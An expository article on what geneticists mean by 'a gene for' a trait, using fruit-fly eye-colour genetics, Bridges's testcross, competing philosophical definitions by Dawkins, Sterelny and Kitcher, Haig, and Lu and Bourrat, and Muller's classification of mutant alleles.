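# What "a gene for" a trait means: alleles, alternatives and differences

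## What does a geneticist mean by "a gene for" a trait?

Geneticists and news reports about genetics often refer to "a gene for" a trait, such as blue eyes, breast cancer or long life. A gene is, roughly, a piece of hereditary material that parents pass to their offspring, and a trait is any observable feature of an organism. Geneticists, when they are careful, have mostly used the expression to mean that a difference in the gene makes a difference in the trait. For example, if two people are otherwise alike, the one with the gene for blue eyes has blue eyes and the one with a different version of that gene has brown. People also take the expression to mean that the gene makes the trait, so that an organism with the gene for blue eyes carries an instruction for blueness. The same ambiguity has appeared more recently among researchers who study the components of artificial neural networks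 and ask which one is "for" a given behaviour.

Eye colour shows how far the readings diverge. At the molecular level there are no genes for blue eyes, as Nicholson (2026) points out in *The Organism as a System*. People have blue eyes when they lack the genetic means to produce enough melanin, the dark pigment, to make them brown. A geneticist can still explain why someone has blue eyes rather than brown ones, but cannot use the same method to explain why the person has eyes.

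The protein that cells make from BRCA1, the well-known "gene for breast cancer", protects the genome and helps to prevent tumours. The label is therefore backwards if it is taken to mean that the gene produces cancer, and it makes sense only as shorthand for a comparison. Women with one damaged copy have a far higher risk of breast or ovarian cancer than women with two intact copies, up to 80% by the age of 70 according to Orgogozo, Morizot and Martin (2015) in *The differential view of genotype–phenotype relationships*.

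### Purple eyes

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* normally has red eyes. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who began breeding these flies at Columbia University before 1910, and his students kept finding mutants with eyes of other colours, including one they named purple. A fly's genes come in pairs, at corresponding positions on the two chromosomes of a pair. The purple gene is on the second of the fly's four chromosome pairs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* uses it to introduce the basic terms. A gene's position on a chromosome is its locus. The versions of a gene that can occupy a locus are its alleles, here the wild-type allele, which is the usual one in nature, and the purple allele. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries, and its phenotype is its observable traits.

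A fly with two wild-type alleles at this locus has red eyes, and a fly with two purple alleles has purple eyes. A fly with one of each also has red eyes and looks the same as a fly with two wild-type alleles. Geneticists therefore call the wild-type allele dominant and the purple allele recessive.

To say what the purple allele does, one has to specify two other alleles. The alternative allele is the one that purple replaces, which here is wild type. The partner allele is the one on the matching chromosome, which stays the same during the replacement. Replacing wild type with purple changes a fly's eyes from red to purple if the partner is purple, but has no visible effect if the partner is wild type. The alternative and the partner are easy to confuse because both are wild type in a fly with one allele of each kind, but purple is compared only with the alternative, while the partner is part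 of the background held fixed for that comparison.

The rest of the setting includes the genetic background, meaning all the fly's genes at other loci. One example of its importance is an allele that Morgan's group called cream. Cream has no visible effect on most eye colours, but in flies that already have the pale eye colour eosin, it makes the eyes paler still. Whether cream is "a gene for pale eyes" therefore depends on the fly's other genes.

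### Bridges's cross

Calvin Bridges, one of Morgan's students, carried out a cross that the philosopher of biology Kenneth Waters describes in *Genes Made Molecular* (1994). It involves purple and a second recessive allele, vestigial, which leaves the fly with shrivelled stumps for wings. When flies with purple eyes and vestigial wings are mated to ordinary flies, the offspring all look ordinary, but each carries one chromosome with both mutant alleles and one with both wild-type alleles. Bridges then mated such hybrids to flies with purple eyes and vestigial wings, which is called a testcross. The mutant parent contributes the same recessive alleles to every offspring, so differences in the offspring's eye colour and wing shape depend on which alleles came from the hybrid parent.

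| Eyes | Wings | Number of flies |
|---|---|---|
| red | normal | 1,339 |
| purple | vestigial | 1,195 |
| red | vestigial | 151 |
| purple | normal | 154 |

Of the 2,839 flies, 1,490 had red eyes and 1,349 had purple. That is close to the even split expected if half of the hybrid's eggs carry each allele. Purple flies were somewhat fewer, probably because some mutants died young.

If Bridges had found only the first two kinds of fly, every purple-eyed fly would have had vestigial wings, and he could not have told whether he was dealing with two alleles or with one allele that had two effects. Alleles with more than one effect are common. One that Morgan's group called rudimentary alters the wings, the legs, the number of eggs a female lays and the fly's chances of survival. The 305 flies in the last two rows show that Bridges was dealing with two alleles. The 154 flies with purple eyes and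 normal wings have the same wings as the 1,339 with red eyes and normal wings, but different eyes, so whatever accounts for the difference in the eyes cannot be what accounts for vestigial wings. The 151 flies with red eyes and vestigial wings likewise show that whatever accounts for vestigial wings does not also make the eyes purple.

Morgan proposed that the two chromosomes of a pair sometimes exchange segments when an egg forms. If purple and vestigial were on different chromosomes, there would have been about 710 of each of the four kinds of fly. Instead, the new combinations made up 10.7% of the total. Morgan's group used such percentages as a measure of the distance between loci, which let them map chromosomes without knowing what a gene consisted of.

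From these numbers, Bridges could trace the difference in eye colour only to a stretch of chromosome, which can hold many genes. The cross separates the cause of purple eyes from the cause of vestigial wings, but narrowing the stretch further would take crosses with genes closer to the one being traced.

### Twenty-five loci and one eye

A more important limit is that Bridges's experiment could not show how a fly builds an eye, however many flies he bred. By 1915 Morgan's group had found mutations affecting eye colour at 25 loci, and they supposed that there were many more. They concluded that the normal alleles at all or most of these loci have something to do with the normal red. A purple eye, then, is as much the product of 25 or more genes as a red one is. Morgan's group explained that when they called an allele the cause of an eye colour, they meant only that it was the difference between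 the two flies. They also made the much bolder claim that scientists in every other field mean the same thing by "cause".

Morgan had not always written this way. In an early notation he supposed that the red eye contained red, pink and orange pigments, each with its own factor (R, P and O). A fly that lost R had pink eyes, and one that lost P had vermilion eyes. Under this scheme, "the gene for pink eyes" could mean two things. If it means the gene that makes pink pigment, it is P, which ordinary red-eyed flies also have. If it means the gene that differs between pink-eyed and red-eyed flies, it is the altered R. These are different loci, so a geneticist who confused them would look for the gene on the wrong part of the map.

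Another fault of the notation was that it treated every mutant as a fly with something missing. Some early Mendelians generalized this and inferred the absence of a gene from the absence of a trait, as they did with the combs of chickens. A cross between birds with "rose" and "pea" combs gives a new form, walnut, and in the next generation about one bird in sixteen has the plain single comb that neither grandparent had. They took such a bird to lack both the rose factor and the pea factor. Morgan's group replied that the ratios are the same if the single-combed bird carries other alleles at those two loci, and the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken has a single comb. A breeding ratio is evidence that two birds differ at a locus, but not that one of them lacks a gene there.

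A single gene can also affect several traits. Morgan's famous white-eye allele affects traits besides eye colour, and rudimentary wings are only the most conspicuous effect of the allele named after them. Breeders name an allele after the effect they notice most. In the first years of Mendelism, many of them treated the trait itself as the unit of heredity, a mistake that the historian Elof Carlson later called the "unit-character fallacy".

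Critics of the time objected that no single factor could be responsible for a character, because an organism is a whole that determines its parts. This is a good objection if "a gene for" a trait means a gene that makes the trait. Morgan's group could agree with nearly all of it, since they held only that a single genetic difference may cause two organisms to differ in a character. That claim is compatible with any amount of interaction during development.

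### A word free of hypotheses

The word "gene" had a similarly modest meaning at first. In the 1880s the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries proposed hereditary particles called pangens, which moved out of the nucleus into the rest of the cell. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen shortened "pangen" to "gen" in 1909, as *100 years of the theory of the gene* recounts, but he did not keep de Vries's hypothesis about particles. He wanted his term to be "completely free of any hypothesis" about where genes are or what they consist of, as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*.

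Johannsen also coined "genotype" and "phenotype", and his experiments with beans show why he wanted two words. Bean plants fertilise themselves, so all the descendants of one bean have practically the same genotype. The beans within such a line still varied in weight, but when Johannsen planted the heavy ones and the light ones separately, their offspring showed the same spread of weights. The heavy and light beans differed in phenotype but not in genotype. Conversely, red-eyed flies with and without a hidden purple allele have different genotypes but the same phenotype.

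If the concept of a gene assumes nothing about what genes are made of, a breeder's only evidence that two genotypes differ is a detectable difference in the organisms or their descendants. That makes it easy to treat the gene as nothing more than a detectable difference between genotypes. Johannsen tended toward this view when he advised geneticists in 1911 to use the notion of "genes for a particular character" warily or give it up. He also doubted that such differences would ever add up to the whole of heredity. In 1923 he remarked that Morgan's flies remain flies however many of their good genes they lose, and he believed that organisms have some central element that crosses had not divided into factors. Later genetics has not supported the idea of a central element, but the observation behind it was sound, because a cross needs parents that differ and so cannot reveal what all flies have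 in common.

In his Nobel address, written in 1933, Morgan also said it made no difference to breeding experiments whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his school was concerned with how a change in a gene related to a change in a trait.

Waters turned this practice into an explicit account of what the classical geneticists meant by a gene. Its central principle is that a difference in a gene causes a uniform difference in phenotype in a particular genetic and environmental context. "Uniform" means that replacing one allele with another has the same kind of effect each time in that context. Specifying the context allows for cases like cream, which lightens eosin eyes and no others. Because the principle concerns differences, it applies however many genes contribute to a trait and however many traits a gene affects.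 It seems to describe accurately what Bridges was doing, but it is undemanding. With a narrow enough context, almost any gene that ever affects a trait will count as making a difference to it.

Waters distinguished this classical concept from a molecular one, on which a gene is a stretch of DNA that codes for a product. Having two concepts still causes confusion. Genome databases use the molecular concept, and Orgogozo and colleagues note that the locus behind a difference in phenotype need not be a gene in that sense. It may be a single base pair, a cluster of genes, or a stretch of DNA that regulates a gene without coding for anything. For example, human populations differ in the ability to digest milk because of differences in a regulatory element of the gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar. "The gene for digesting milk" could therefore mean either the DNA that codes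 for lactase or the regulatory DNA in which people differ.

### This rather than that

Part of the difficulty lies in ordinary language. "Your hair is brown" can be a plain description of the pigments in someone's hair, or it can mean that the hair is brown and not some other colour, as Orgogozo and colleagues observe. Speakers seldom say which they intend, and seldom name the other colour. The remedy is to write the missing terms in. A difference-making claim then has this form:

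*In setting S, factor C's being in state c rather than c\* makes outcome E take the value e rather than e\*.*

For Bridges's flies, C is the allele from the hybrid parent, c is purple and c\* is wild type. E is eye colour, e is purple and e\* is red. S includes a purple partner allele, the genetic background and the conditions in the culture bottle. When the outcome depends on chance, as with BRCA1, the claim is that having c rather than c\* changes the probability of e.

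Holding S fixed means keeping it the same on both sides of the comparison, though it can still be active. The other 24 loci are active in both the red-eyed fly and the purple-eyed one, and they are left out of the explanation only because they do the same thing in both. C and E can also belong to different organisms. In the snail *Lymnaea peregra*, a single locus determines whether the shell coils to the left or to the right, but the direction depends on the genotype of the snail's mother.

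Changing any of the terms makes a new claim, which needs its own evidence. Bridges's cross explains why some flies had purple eyes rather than red. To explain why a fly has eyes rather than none, a geneticist would need to compare it with flies without eyes. Morgan's group had such flies, in a mutant strain they called eyeless. Crossing them with ordinary flies traces this difference to another locus, on another chromosome.

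## How has "a gene for X" been defined precisely?

The biologist Richard Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, spelled out what geneticists leave unsaid when they speak of "a gene for" a trait. He was replying to the philosopher Mary Midgley, who had argued that selection could not work on single genes in the way he described unless behaviour came in separate units, each governed by one gene. Dawkins answered that geneticists do not assume this. "G1 is a gene for P1", he wrote, is always shorthand. It implies that at least one other allele, G2, exists or could exist at the same locus, and that an individual could have at least one other characteristic, P2, instead of P1. It also implies a normal environment for development, including the other genes common in the population. Under those conditions, G1 is a gene for P1 if it is responsible for the difference between individuals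 who have it and those who do not.

A gene can therefore be "for" a trait only in comparison with an alternative. Dawkins held that the phrase "gene for brown eyes" would strictly be meaningless if every person had two copies of the allele for brown eyes and no other eye colour ever occurred. The DNA would still contribute to the pigment. The alternative need only be possible, however, so an allele that every member of a species shares can still be "for" something in comparison with a mutation that might arise.

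### A gene for reading

In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins (1982) recalls a public debate in which the biologist John Maynard Smith mentioned a hypothetical "gene for skill in tying shoelaces". The students in the audience were in uproar because they thought this was an extreme claim about the power of genes. Dawkins considered the claim modest and defended it with an example that sounds even more outrageous.

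Reading is a complex learned skill that depends on many genes. Suppose an allele, G2, causes a brain lesion that leaves people unable to learn to read but otherwise normal. Geneticists would call G2 a gene for dyslexia. By the same convention, they would have to call G1, the allele that nearly everyone else has at that locus, a gene for reading. Dawkins knew of no evidence that such a locus exists. He argued that anyone who objects to the label "a gene for reading" must also object to "a gene for tallness" in Mendel's peas, because both labels refer to a difference between two kinds of individual.

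There can be a gene for reading even though reading is complex, because a simple change can cause the difference between two complex states. Dawkins compared the genome to a recipe. If a cook changes one word in a recipe and bakes a hundred cakes from each version, the changed word accounts for the only consistent differences between the two batches, even though no crumb in any cake corresponds to it.

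The label also depends on the environment. G2 would have no effect on reading where nobody was taught to read, and Dawkins imagined cave-dwelling geneticists who knew the same allele as a gene for being unable to read animal footprints. Geneticists still name an allele after its most noticeable effect. An allele that causes total blindness also prevents reading, but no one would find it useful to call it a gene for not reading. On this definition, it is a matter of fact whether an allele makes a difference to reading, but geneticists decide for convenience whether to name it after that effect.

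Dawkins's 1981 wording requires the allele to be "responsible" for the difference. *Genes 'for' Phenotypes* (Kaplan and Pigliucci 2001) attributes to him the weaker view that finding a gene statistically associated with variation in a trait amounts to finding a gene for the trait. Bridges's testcross shows why statistical association is not enough. Of his 1,346 flies with vestigial wings, 89% had purple eyes, compared with 10% of the 1,493 flies with normal wings. The vestigial allele therefore predicts purple eyes very well, but only because it lies near the purple allele on the chromosome.

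Even the stronger wording is incomplete, because Dawkins does not mention the partner allele. He imagines a tribe in which almost everybody has G2 and the rare people with G1 are the only ones who can read. Nearly everyone with G1 would have one copy of it and one copy of G2 (about 199 in every 200, if G1 made up 1% of the alleles at the locus and people mated at random), so one copy of G1 must be enough for reading. But Dawkins introduced G2 as an allele that infallibly causes the lesion in its possessors, and these readers possess it too. The two statements are consistent only if the "possessors" of G2 are people with two copies. The slip does not undermine his argument, but a definition that required him to name the partner allele would have prevented it.

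Ordinary vocabulary makes this kind of slip easy. According to a University of Utah note on terminology, some geneticists use "allele" both for a version of a gene and for each copy that a person inherits. In that usage, a person can inherit two alleles (copies) that are the same allele (version), and "the other allele" can mean either a different version of the gene or the person's second copy.

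### A locus that affects a trait

In *The Return of the Gene* (1988), the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher revised the definition to include the partner allele, as part of a defence of the view that selection acts on genes. They first distinguished a trait, P, from its forms. Eye colour, for example, is a trait, and purple is one of its forms, written P\*. A locus affects the trait, and an allele at that locus is "for" one of the forms.

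Geneticists often don't distinguish between a gene for a trait and a version of that gene for a particular form of the trait. The Bactra Review's *The Causes of Evolution* defines only the first: a gene is a gene for height if, all else being equal, different versions of it lead to different distributions of height. Because it refers to distributions, the definition covers cases like BRCA1, where an allele only changes the odds. It is also compatible with large changes in a trait that have nothing to do with genes, such as the increase in Europeans' height over the past few centuries, which came from better food. But it does not specify which version is the one for being tall.

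Sterelny and Kitcher define when a locus L affects a trait P, relative to an environment E and a set of variants V. E includes the organism's DNA at all other loci as well as its surroundings, and V consists of stretches of DNA that could physically occupy L. The locus affects P, relative to E and V, if V contains segments u, v and w such that replacing v with w, in an organism that has u and v at L, would change the form of P while E stays the same. At the purple locus, for example, u and w can both be the purple allele and v the wild-type allele, because replacing wild type with purple turns red eyes purple when the other allele is already purple. One such replacement is enough, even though the same replacement has no visible effect when u is wild type.

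Geneticists usually drop these qualifications and just say that a locus affects eye colour. Sterelny and Kitcher accept this if the locus affects the trait relative to any standard environment and a feasible set of variants. The feasible variants are those found at the locus in members of the species, now or in the past, and those that mutation could easily produce from existing ones.

Sterelny and Kitcher offer two ways of deciding which environments are standard. The simpler is to exclude all rare genetic backgrounds and rare surroundings. This would exclude some *Drosophila* mutations that stop embryos from developing heads, since the alleles for eye colour cannot have their usual effects in those flies. Alternatively, biologists can count rare surroundings as standard unless they grossly disturb development. Surroundings would then be non-standard if they would reduce the mean fitness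 of the species, roughly its average success in leaving offspring, by some chosen factor such as a half.

Kaplan and Pigliucci remark that there is plenty of room to quibble about which environments count as standard and why they deserve special treatment. Reading is an example. People who live without schools raise children successfully, so an environment without schools counts as standard under the fitness test. But no one there learns to read, whichever alleles they have. No locus therefore affects reading in every standard environment, so by this test there are no genes for reading. Under the frequency test, there are genes for reading in a country where nearly all children go to school, but there were none for most of human history.

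The frequency test has a problem with cream, the allele that lightens eosin eyes. Eosin is rare among wild flies, so a standard genetic background does not include it. The cream locus therefore counts as affecting eye colour only if some other feasible variant there affects the eyes of ordinary flies. Morgan's group could still correctly say that cream makes eyes paler in flies with eosin. In both examples, stating the environment is clearer than relying on the word "standard".

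### An allele that is for one form of it

Having defined a locus that affects a trait, Sterelny and Kitcher could define an allele for one of its forms. An allele A at locus L is for P\*, relative to a "local allele" B and an environment E, when three conditions hold:

- (a) L affects P in the species.
- (b) E is a standard environment.
- (c) In E, organisms with A and B at L have P\*.

They apply this to Dawkins's example. Suppose an unusual mutation at one locus results in dyslexia, and the environment includes ordinary schooling, which we can treat as standard for now. The locus affects reading ability because replacing the typical allele with the mutant one changes that ability. The mutant allele is for dyslexia when paired with another mutant allele, since people with two copies cannot read. The typical allele is likewise for reading when paired with another typical allele, since people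 with two copies of it can read.

Under these conditions, an allele can be for more than one trait. Sterelny and Kitcher add that the mutant allele might also make people quick at factoring numbers into primes. It would then be an allele for that skill as well as for dyslexia, and the typical allele would be for reading and for slowness at factoring. Mutations at many other loci might also cause dyslexia, so there might be many genes for reading. The total would probably be larger than Dawkins had in mind, because Sterelny and Kitcher have no rule about which effects are noticeable enough to name. For example, if a mutation at some locus causes total blindness, the typical allele there meets all three conditions for being an allele for reading print.

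### The partner is not the alternative

The "local allele" B is the allele paired with A in the same organism, not the allele with which A is compared, since condition (c) concerns organisms that have both A and B. This distinction matters when the definition is tested on purple eyes. The purple locus affects eye colour, and an ordinary culture bottle can count as a standard environment, so conditions (a) and (b) hold throughout. That leaves only the eye colour of each kind of fly to check.

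| Allele | Partner | Eyes | What the allele is "for", by Sterelny and Kitcher's conditions | Difference it makes, compared with the other allele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| purple | purple | purple | purple eyes | purple rather than red |
| wild type | purple | red | red eyes | red rather than purple |
| purple | wild type | red | red eyes | none |
| wild type | wild type | red | red eyes | none |

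Under this definition, the purple allele is an allele for red eyes when its partner is wild-type. The fly's eyes are red because of the partner, but condition (c) requires only that they be red, not that the purple allele account for the colour. Only condition (a) compares alleles, and it requires only that at least one substitution at the locus change eye colour, even if that substitution does not take place beside B or involve A.

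Sterelny and Kitcher could reply that the odd result is harmless, because they relativized the claim to the partner on purpose. They also say that a geneticist who calls A an allele for P\* without mentioning a partner means either that A is for P\* when paired with the common partner alleles or that it is for P\* when the organism has two copies. The two readings usually agree for a dominant allele, but they conflict for purple. When paired with the common partner, which is wild type, purple is an allele for red eyes, but in a fly with two copies it is an allele for purple eyes. Morgan's group evidently named it for its effect in flies with two copies. If Dawkins's G2 is recessive, it is likewise an allele for reading when paired with the common partner and an allele for dyslexia when a person has two copies.

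The remedy is to write the alternative allele into the claim along with the partner:

*At locus L, beside partner B and in environment E, having allele A rather than allele A′ causes an organism to have P\* rather than P′.*

This is the general form of a difference-making claim, with the partner allele and the environment as the setting. It follows, as the last column of the table shows, that purple is no longer an allele for any eye colour when its partner is wild-type.

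Writing the claim out in full also shows which experiment would test it. If Bridges had mated his hybrids to flies with two wild-type alleles instead of two purple ones, all the offspring would have had red eyes, and the hybrid parent's two alleles would have appeared to have no effect on eye color.

The full form also makes clear, as the short label does not, that a single copy of a normal allele may make no difference in a normal organism. In a fly with two wild-type alleles, replacing either one with purple leaves the eyes red, because the remaining one is sufficient. The eyes turn purple only if both are replaced. Likewise, if G2 is recessive, replacing one copy of G1 with G2 in a person who has two would not affect whether that person can read, but replacing both would. "G1 is a gene for reading" is then true of one copy paired with G2, or of two copies compared with two copies of G2,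 but not of each copy in people with two, who make up most of the population.

### Phenotype as a difference

The evolutionary biologist David Haig (2012), in *The Strategic Gene*, avoids the confusion by defining "phenotype" by comparison with an alternative allele. He starts from a 1915 remark by Alfred Sturtevant, a student of Morgan's, that "a gene for pink eyes" refers only to a difference between flies. Haig uses "phenotype" for a gene's effects rather than an organism's traits. He counts something as an effect only if it differs from what would happen, other things being equal, if the gene were absent or replaced by a variant. A gene's environment is then everything it shares with the alternative.

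In this sense, the environment includes much of what people ordinarily call the organism. The fly's body, its genes at other loci and the partner allele are part of the purple allele's environment, because they would be the same if wild type replaced purple. This definition therefore keeps the partner distinct from the alternative. An allele can also have different effects in different environments, as purple does beside different partners. Biologists call this pattern a reaction norm.

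A stretch of DNA that makes no difference to anything has no phenotype, although Haig still calls it a gene. When an allele does make a difference, its phenotype can extend beyond the body, as in Dawkins's example of the beaver's dam. If beavers with one allele build different dams from beavers with another, the difference between the dams is part of the allele's phenotype.

An allele's phenotype can change even while its DNA stays the same. A new allele spreads through a population because of its effects relative to the older allele. Once it has completely replaced the older allele, it persists because of its effects relative to later mutations. Some of those mutations stop the gene from working, while others make it active in a new type of cell, and the established allele has a different phenotype relative to each kind.

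Accidents are harder to fit in. Haig divides a gene's whole world into phenotype, which is what differs from the alternative's world, and environment, which is what the two worlds share. But he also says that if a frog loses a leg in a purely random event, the missing leg is not part of any gene's phenotype, although the way the frog copes with the loss may be. If the frog with the alternative allele still has all its legs, the missing leg is not part of the environment either. The phrase "other things being equal" is needed to deal with such cases. If many frogs with each allele are compared, and the accidents are truly random, both groups should lose legs at about the same rate.

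A definition must also specify how much of the chromosome counts as one gene. Haig looks at how often two neighbouring segments, X and Y, occur together. If they are independent, the frequency of the combination, P(XY), equals P(X) × P(Y). Among the chromosomes that Bridges's hybrids passed on, about 48% carried purple and 47% carried vestigial. If the two were independent, about 23% would have carried both, but 42% did. When two segments always occur together, selection cannot distinguish their effects, and Haig treats them as one gene. When they are independent, each is part of the other's environment. Between these extremes, the boundary is a matter of convenience. Dawkins similarly counts any portion of a chromosome as a gene if it could last for enough generations to serve as a unit of selection. An experimenter can still separate linked segments, as Bridges did, to find out which one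 causes an effect.

"The gene" can also mean either a single molecule or many copies, and the "strategic gene" of Haig's title addresses this ambiguity. The copies of an allele that affect a fly's eye colour are in the eye's cells and perish with the fly, while the copies that the next generation inherits are in the fly's eggs or sperm. Haig defines the strategic gene as the set of copies that cause an effect, together with the copies of the same kind that are more likely to replicate as a result. The set can span several animals. When mouse pups huddle on a cold night, copies in one pup's fat cells help to produce heat, which benefits copies in its siblings' reproductive cells.

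Haig calls an effect of a gene a function only if it has helped the gene to be passed on, and calls other effects side-effects. A gene can therefore have a phenotype, in his sense, without having a function. Kaplan and Pigliucci, however, object to definitions like Dawkins's because they think the word "for" implies a function.

### Differences outside DNA

If a gene is any heritable thing that makes a difference, it need not be a DNA sequence. Haig partly accepts this view when he discusses methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, which can change a gene's activity without changing its sequence. He is willing to treat the methylated and unmethylated versions of a sequence as alternative genes if the methylation is more or less permanent and passes faithfully to descendants. If a lineage switches back and forth between the two states, he treats the switching as part of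 the gene's phenotype.

Lu and Bourrat (2017), in *The Evolutionary Gene and the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*, go further and drop DNA from the definition. They adopt the philosophers Paul Griffiths and Eva Neumann-Held's notion of an "evolutionary gene", any heritable unit that causes a difference in phenotype. They argue that the mathematical models of evolution have never required a narrower definition. In these models, genes account for inherited differences in a trait, and the equations are the same whatever the genes are made of.

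One of Lu and Bourrat's examples is a strain of mice in which a mutant allele of the KIT gene causes a white tail tip. When researchers bred mice with one mutant and one normal allele, most of the offspring with two normal alleles also had white tail tips, and the pattern persisted for about five generations. The cause was RNA, a molecule related to DNA, which the father's mutant allele had produced and his sperm had carried to the offspring. A white-tailed mouse with two normal alleles has the same alleles at the KIT locus as an ordinary mouse, so no allele there can explain the difference between them. The general form of the claim still applies if the factor is the inherited RNA and the comparison is between a mouse that received it and one that did not. Lu and Bourrat therefore count the RNA as an evolutionary gene for white tail tips.

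Some genetically identical mice have different fur colours because the agouti gene is methylated to different degrees, and offspring can inherit the methylation pattern. The single-celled organism *Paramecium* uses the arrangement of the tiny hairs on its parent's surface as a template for its own, so a change in the arrangement can be inherited without any change in DNA.

Lu and Bourrat also redefine a gene's environment as the factors that the gene does not influence but that may influence the trait. The accident in which the frog lost a leg is part of the environment, because no gene influenced it. But if a heritable difference leads some animals to settle in sunny places and others in rainy places, and the weather affects their height, then the weather is part of the phenotype of that heritable difference.

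On Haig's view, an allele with no alternative has no phenotype, so critics may feel that a definition that does not mention an alternative is safer. Lu and Bourrat see this as little of a drawback for Haig's view, because evolution by natural selection requires variation, and new variants keep arising even in a population that is currently uniform. They also hold that establishing a cause requires comparing at least two states of affairs.

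Lu and Bourrat's broad notion of inheritance is more debatable, as their example of stressed rats shows. A stressed mother licks and grooms her pups less. This lowers serotonin, a chemical messenger, in the pups' brains, which increases methylation of a gene involved in the response to stress. The daughters grow up stressed and treat their own pups the same way. Lu and Bourrat accept whatever the mother transmits as an evolutionary gene, provided that the behaviour recurs over generations and can be traced to something internal to her. But no single thing passes from mother to daughter as a DNA sequence does. Each generation rebuilds the methylation through behaviour, and it is not obvious whether the gene is the methylation, the state of the mother's brain or the whole cycle.

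It is also unclear how long a difference has to last. Dawkins's gene must be able to survive enough generations to serve as a unit of selection, and five generations of white tail tips may not be enough. Lu and Bourrat accept that differences outside DNA are often less stable, but reply that a change in a population over a single generation is evolution. That makes their definition easy to satisfy, so a researcher who relies on it should also report how long the difference persists.

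| Definition | What the gene is compared with | What is held fixed | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawkins | Another allele at the locus, actual or potential | A normal environment, including the other common genes | What the partner allele is, and which environments are normal |
| Sterelny and Kitcher | No particular allele, provided that some substitution at the locus changes the trait | The partner allele and a standard environment | Whether the allele itself accounts for the trait, and where the cut-offs for "standard" lie |
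| Haig | A chosen alternative, real or hypothetical, or the gene's absence | Everything that the alternatives share | Which alternative to choose, and where on the chromosome the gene ends |
| Lu and Bourrat | Another heritable difference-maker, in DNA or outside it | Factors that the gene does not influence | How long the difference must last, and which part of a cycle of causes is the gene |

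## How does the claim change with the alternative allele, the environment and the population?

The white locus of the fruit fly is named after the white-eyed mutant that Morgan found in 1910. Its many alleles give eye colours from white through pale yellow to almost the normal red, as *No apparent role for the Wari insulator in transcriptional regulation* describes. Geneticists named one allele of middling strength after the apricot because it gives eyes of that colour.

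The locus is on the X chromosome, and a male fly has only one X, so he has only one allele at this locus. This makes it easy to change the alternative and nothing else. A male with the apricot allele has less pigment in his eyes than a male with the wild-type allele, but more than a male with the white allele. A geneticist who had only kept red-eyed flies would therefore be right to call apricot a gene for pale eyes, and one who had only kept white-eyed flies would be right to call it a gene for coloured eyes.

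### Counting copies

The apricot allele could make eyes paler than red in two ways. It might help make pigment but do it badly, or it might interfere with pigment production by other genes. A comparison with wild type cannot distinguish the two, because the eyes would be paler either way. Hermann Muller, another of Morgan's students, distinguished them by changing the number of copies of the allele, as he explained in *Evidence of the Precision of Genetic Adaptation* (1948).

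Muller irradiated flies to break their chromosomes, then bred from offspring that had received either an extra fragment containing the gene or a chromosome missing that fragment. An ordinary apricot female has two copies of the allele. Females with one copy had eyes about half as dark, and those with three had distinctly darker eyes, though still not as dark as normal red. As a check, he added a slightly smaller fragment from the same region without the locus, which had no effect. The apricot allele must therefore help to make pigment, because extra copies would have made the eyes paler if it interfered with pigment production.

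Changing the number of copies of the white allele made no detectable difference to eye colour. For this trait, then, having the white allele is like having no gene there.

Muller had named these patterns in 1932, as part of a scheme of five classes. A hypomorph, such as apricot, works in the same direction as the normal allele "but not so strongly", according to the definition quoted in *Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?* (Warnecke, 2026). An amorph, such as white, has no detectable effect of its own.

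| Class | Effect of the mutant allele | What changing the number of copies does |
|---|---|---|
| Amorph | None detectable | Extra mutant copies make no difference |
| Hypomorph | Like the normal allele's, but weaker | Extra mutant copies bring the trait closer to normal |
| Hypermorph | Like the normal allele's, but stronger | Extra mutant copies take the trait further from normal, and extra normal copies push it the same way |
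| Neomorph | One that the normal allele does not have | Extra normal copies do not reduce the effect |
| Antimorph | Opposite to the normal allele's | Extra mutant copies make the trait less normal, and extra normal copies make it more so |

Muller classed Bar as a neomorph. This mutation changes the number and arrangement of the facets in a fly's eye and reduces the eye to a narrow strip. He found that most mutations were hypomorphs or amorphs. All five names describe a mutant by comparison with the normal allele, so they too depend on the alternative allele. If geneticists had used apricot as their reference, they would have had to class wild type as a hypermorph.

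Muller had the most difficulty with antimorphs. By 1948 he had decided that his earlier criteria for them were inadequate, because a mutant allele and a normal one in the same animal may compete, for example for raw material, and competition can look like opposition. He concluded that a proper test must vary the number of copies of one allele while the other is absent.

*Mutations in Conserved Residues of the C. elegans microRNA Argonaute ALG-1* comes close to that design. It describes two mutant alleles of a gene that helps to time the development of the worm *C. elegans*. Worms with one mutant and one normal copy looked normal. When the researchers paired a mutant copy with a copy that makes no product, only 21–31% of young adults formed complete alae, the ridges along an adult worm's sides. Worms with no product from either copy did better. An allele that was only weak or inactive could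 not have this effect, since at worst it would leave the worm as badly off as one without the gene. The researchers suggest that the altered protein interferes with a related protein that otherwise does part of the same job. These two alleles had no visible effect beside a normal copy, although Open Genetics' *Muller's Morphs* describes antimorphs as dominant.

Geneticists now mostly group amorphs and hypomorphs as "loss of function" and hypermorphs and neomorphs as "gain of function". Warnecke shows that which label applies often depends on the outcome one looks at. For example, a mutation in the human ion channel TRPV4 lets more ions through, so researchers classify it as a gain. It does this by loosening a molecular latch that normally favours the closed position, so at the level of the protein it has removed an interaction and added none. The mutation is therefore a loss if one looks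 at the latch instead of the flow of ions, even though the alleles and the setting are the same.

### One copy is nearly as good as two

Unlike flies with different numbers of apricot alleles, flies with one, two or three copies of the wild-type allele at the white locus usually look the same, Muller reported, or differ so slightly that people seldom notice. He explained this with a curve of pigment against gene activity. Pigment rises almost in proportion to activity when activity is low, as it is with apricot, but the curve levels off at higher activity, and the wild-type allele is already on the flat part.

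This would also explain why most normal alleles are dominant. A female with one wild-type allele and one white allele has about half the usual activity, but half is enough for red eyes. Lindsley and Grell (1972) note in their catalogue of fruit fly mutants that such females have less red pigment than females with two wild-type alleles, so the dominance is not quite complete. Whether replacing one wild-type copy with white "makes a difference to eye colour" therefore depends on whether one measures the pigment or just looks at the fly.

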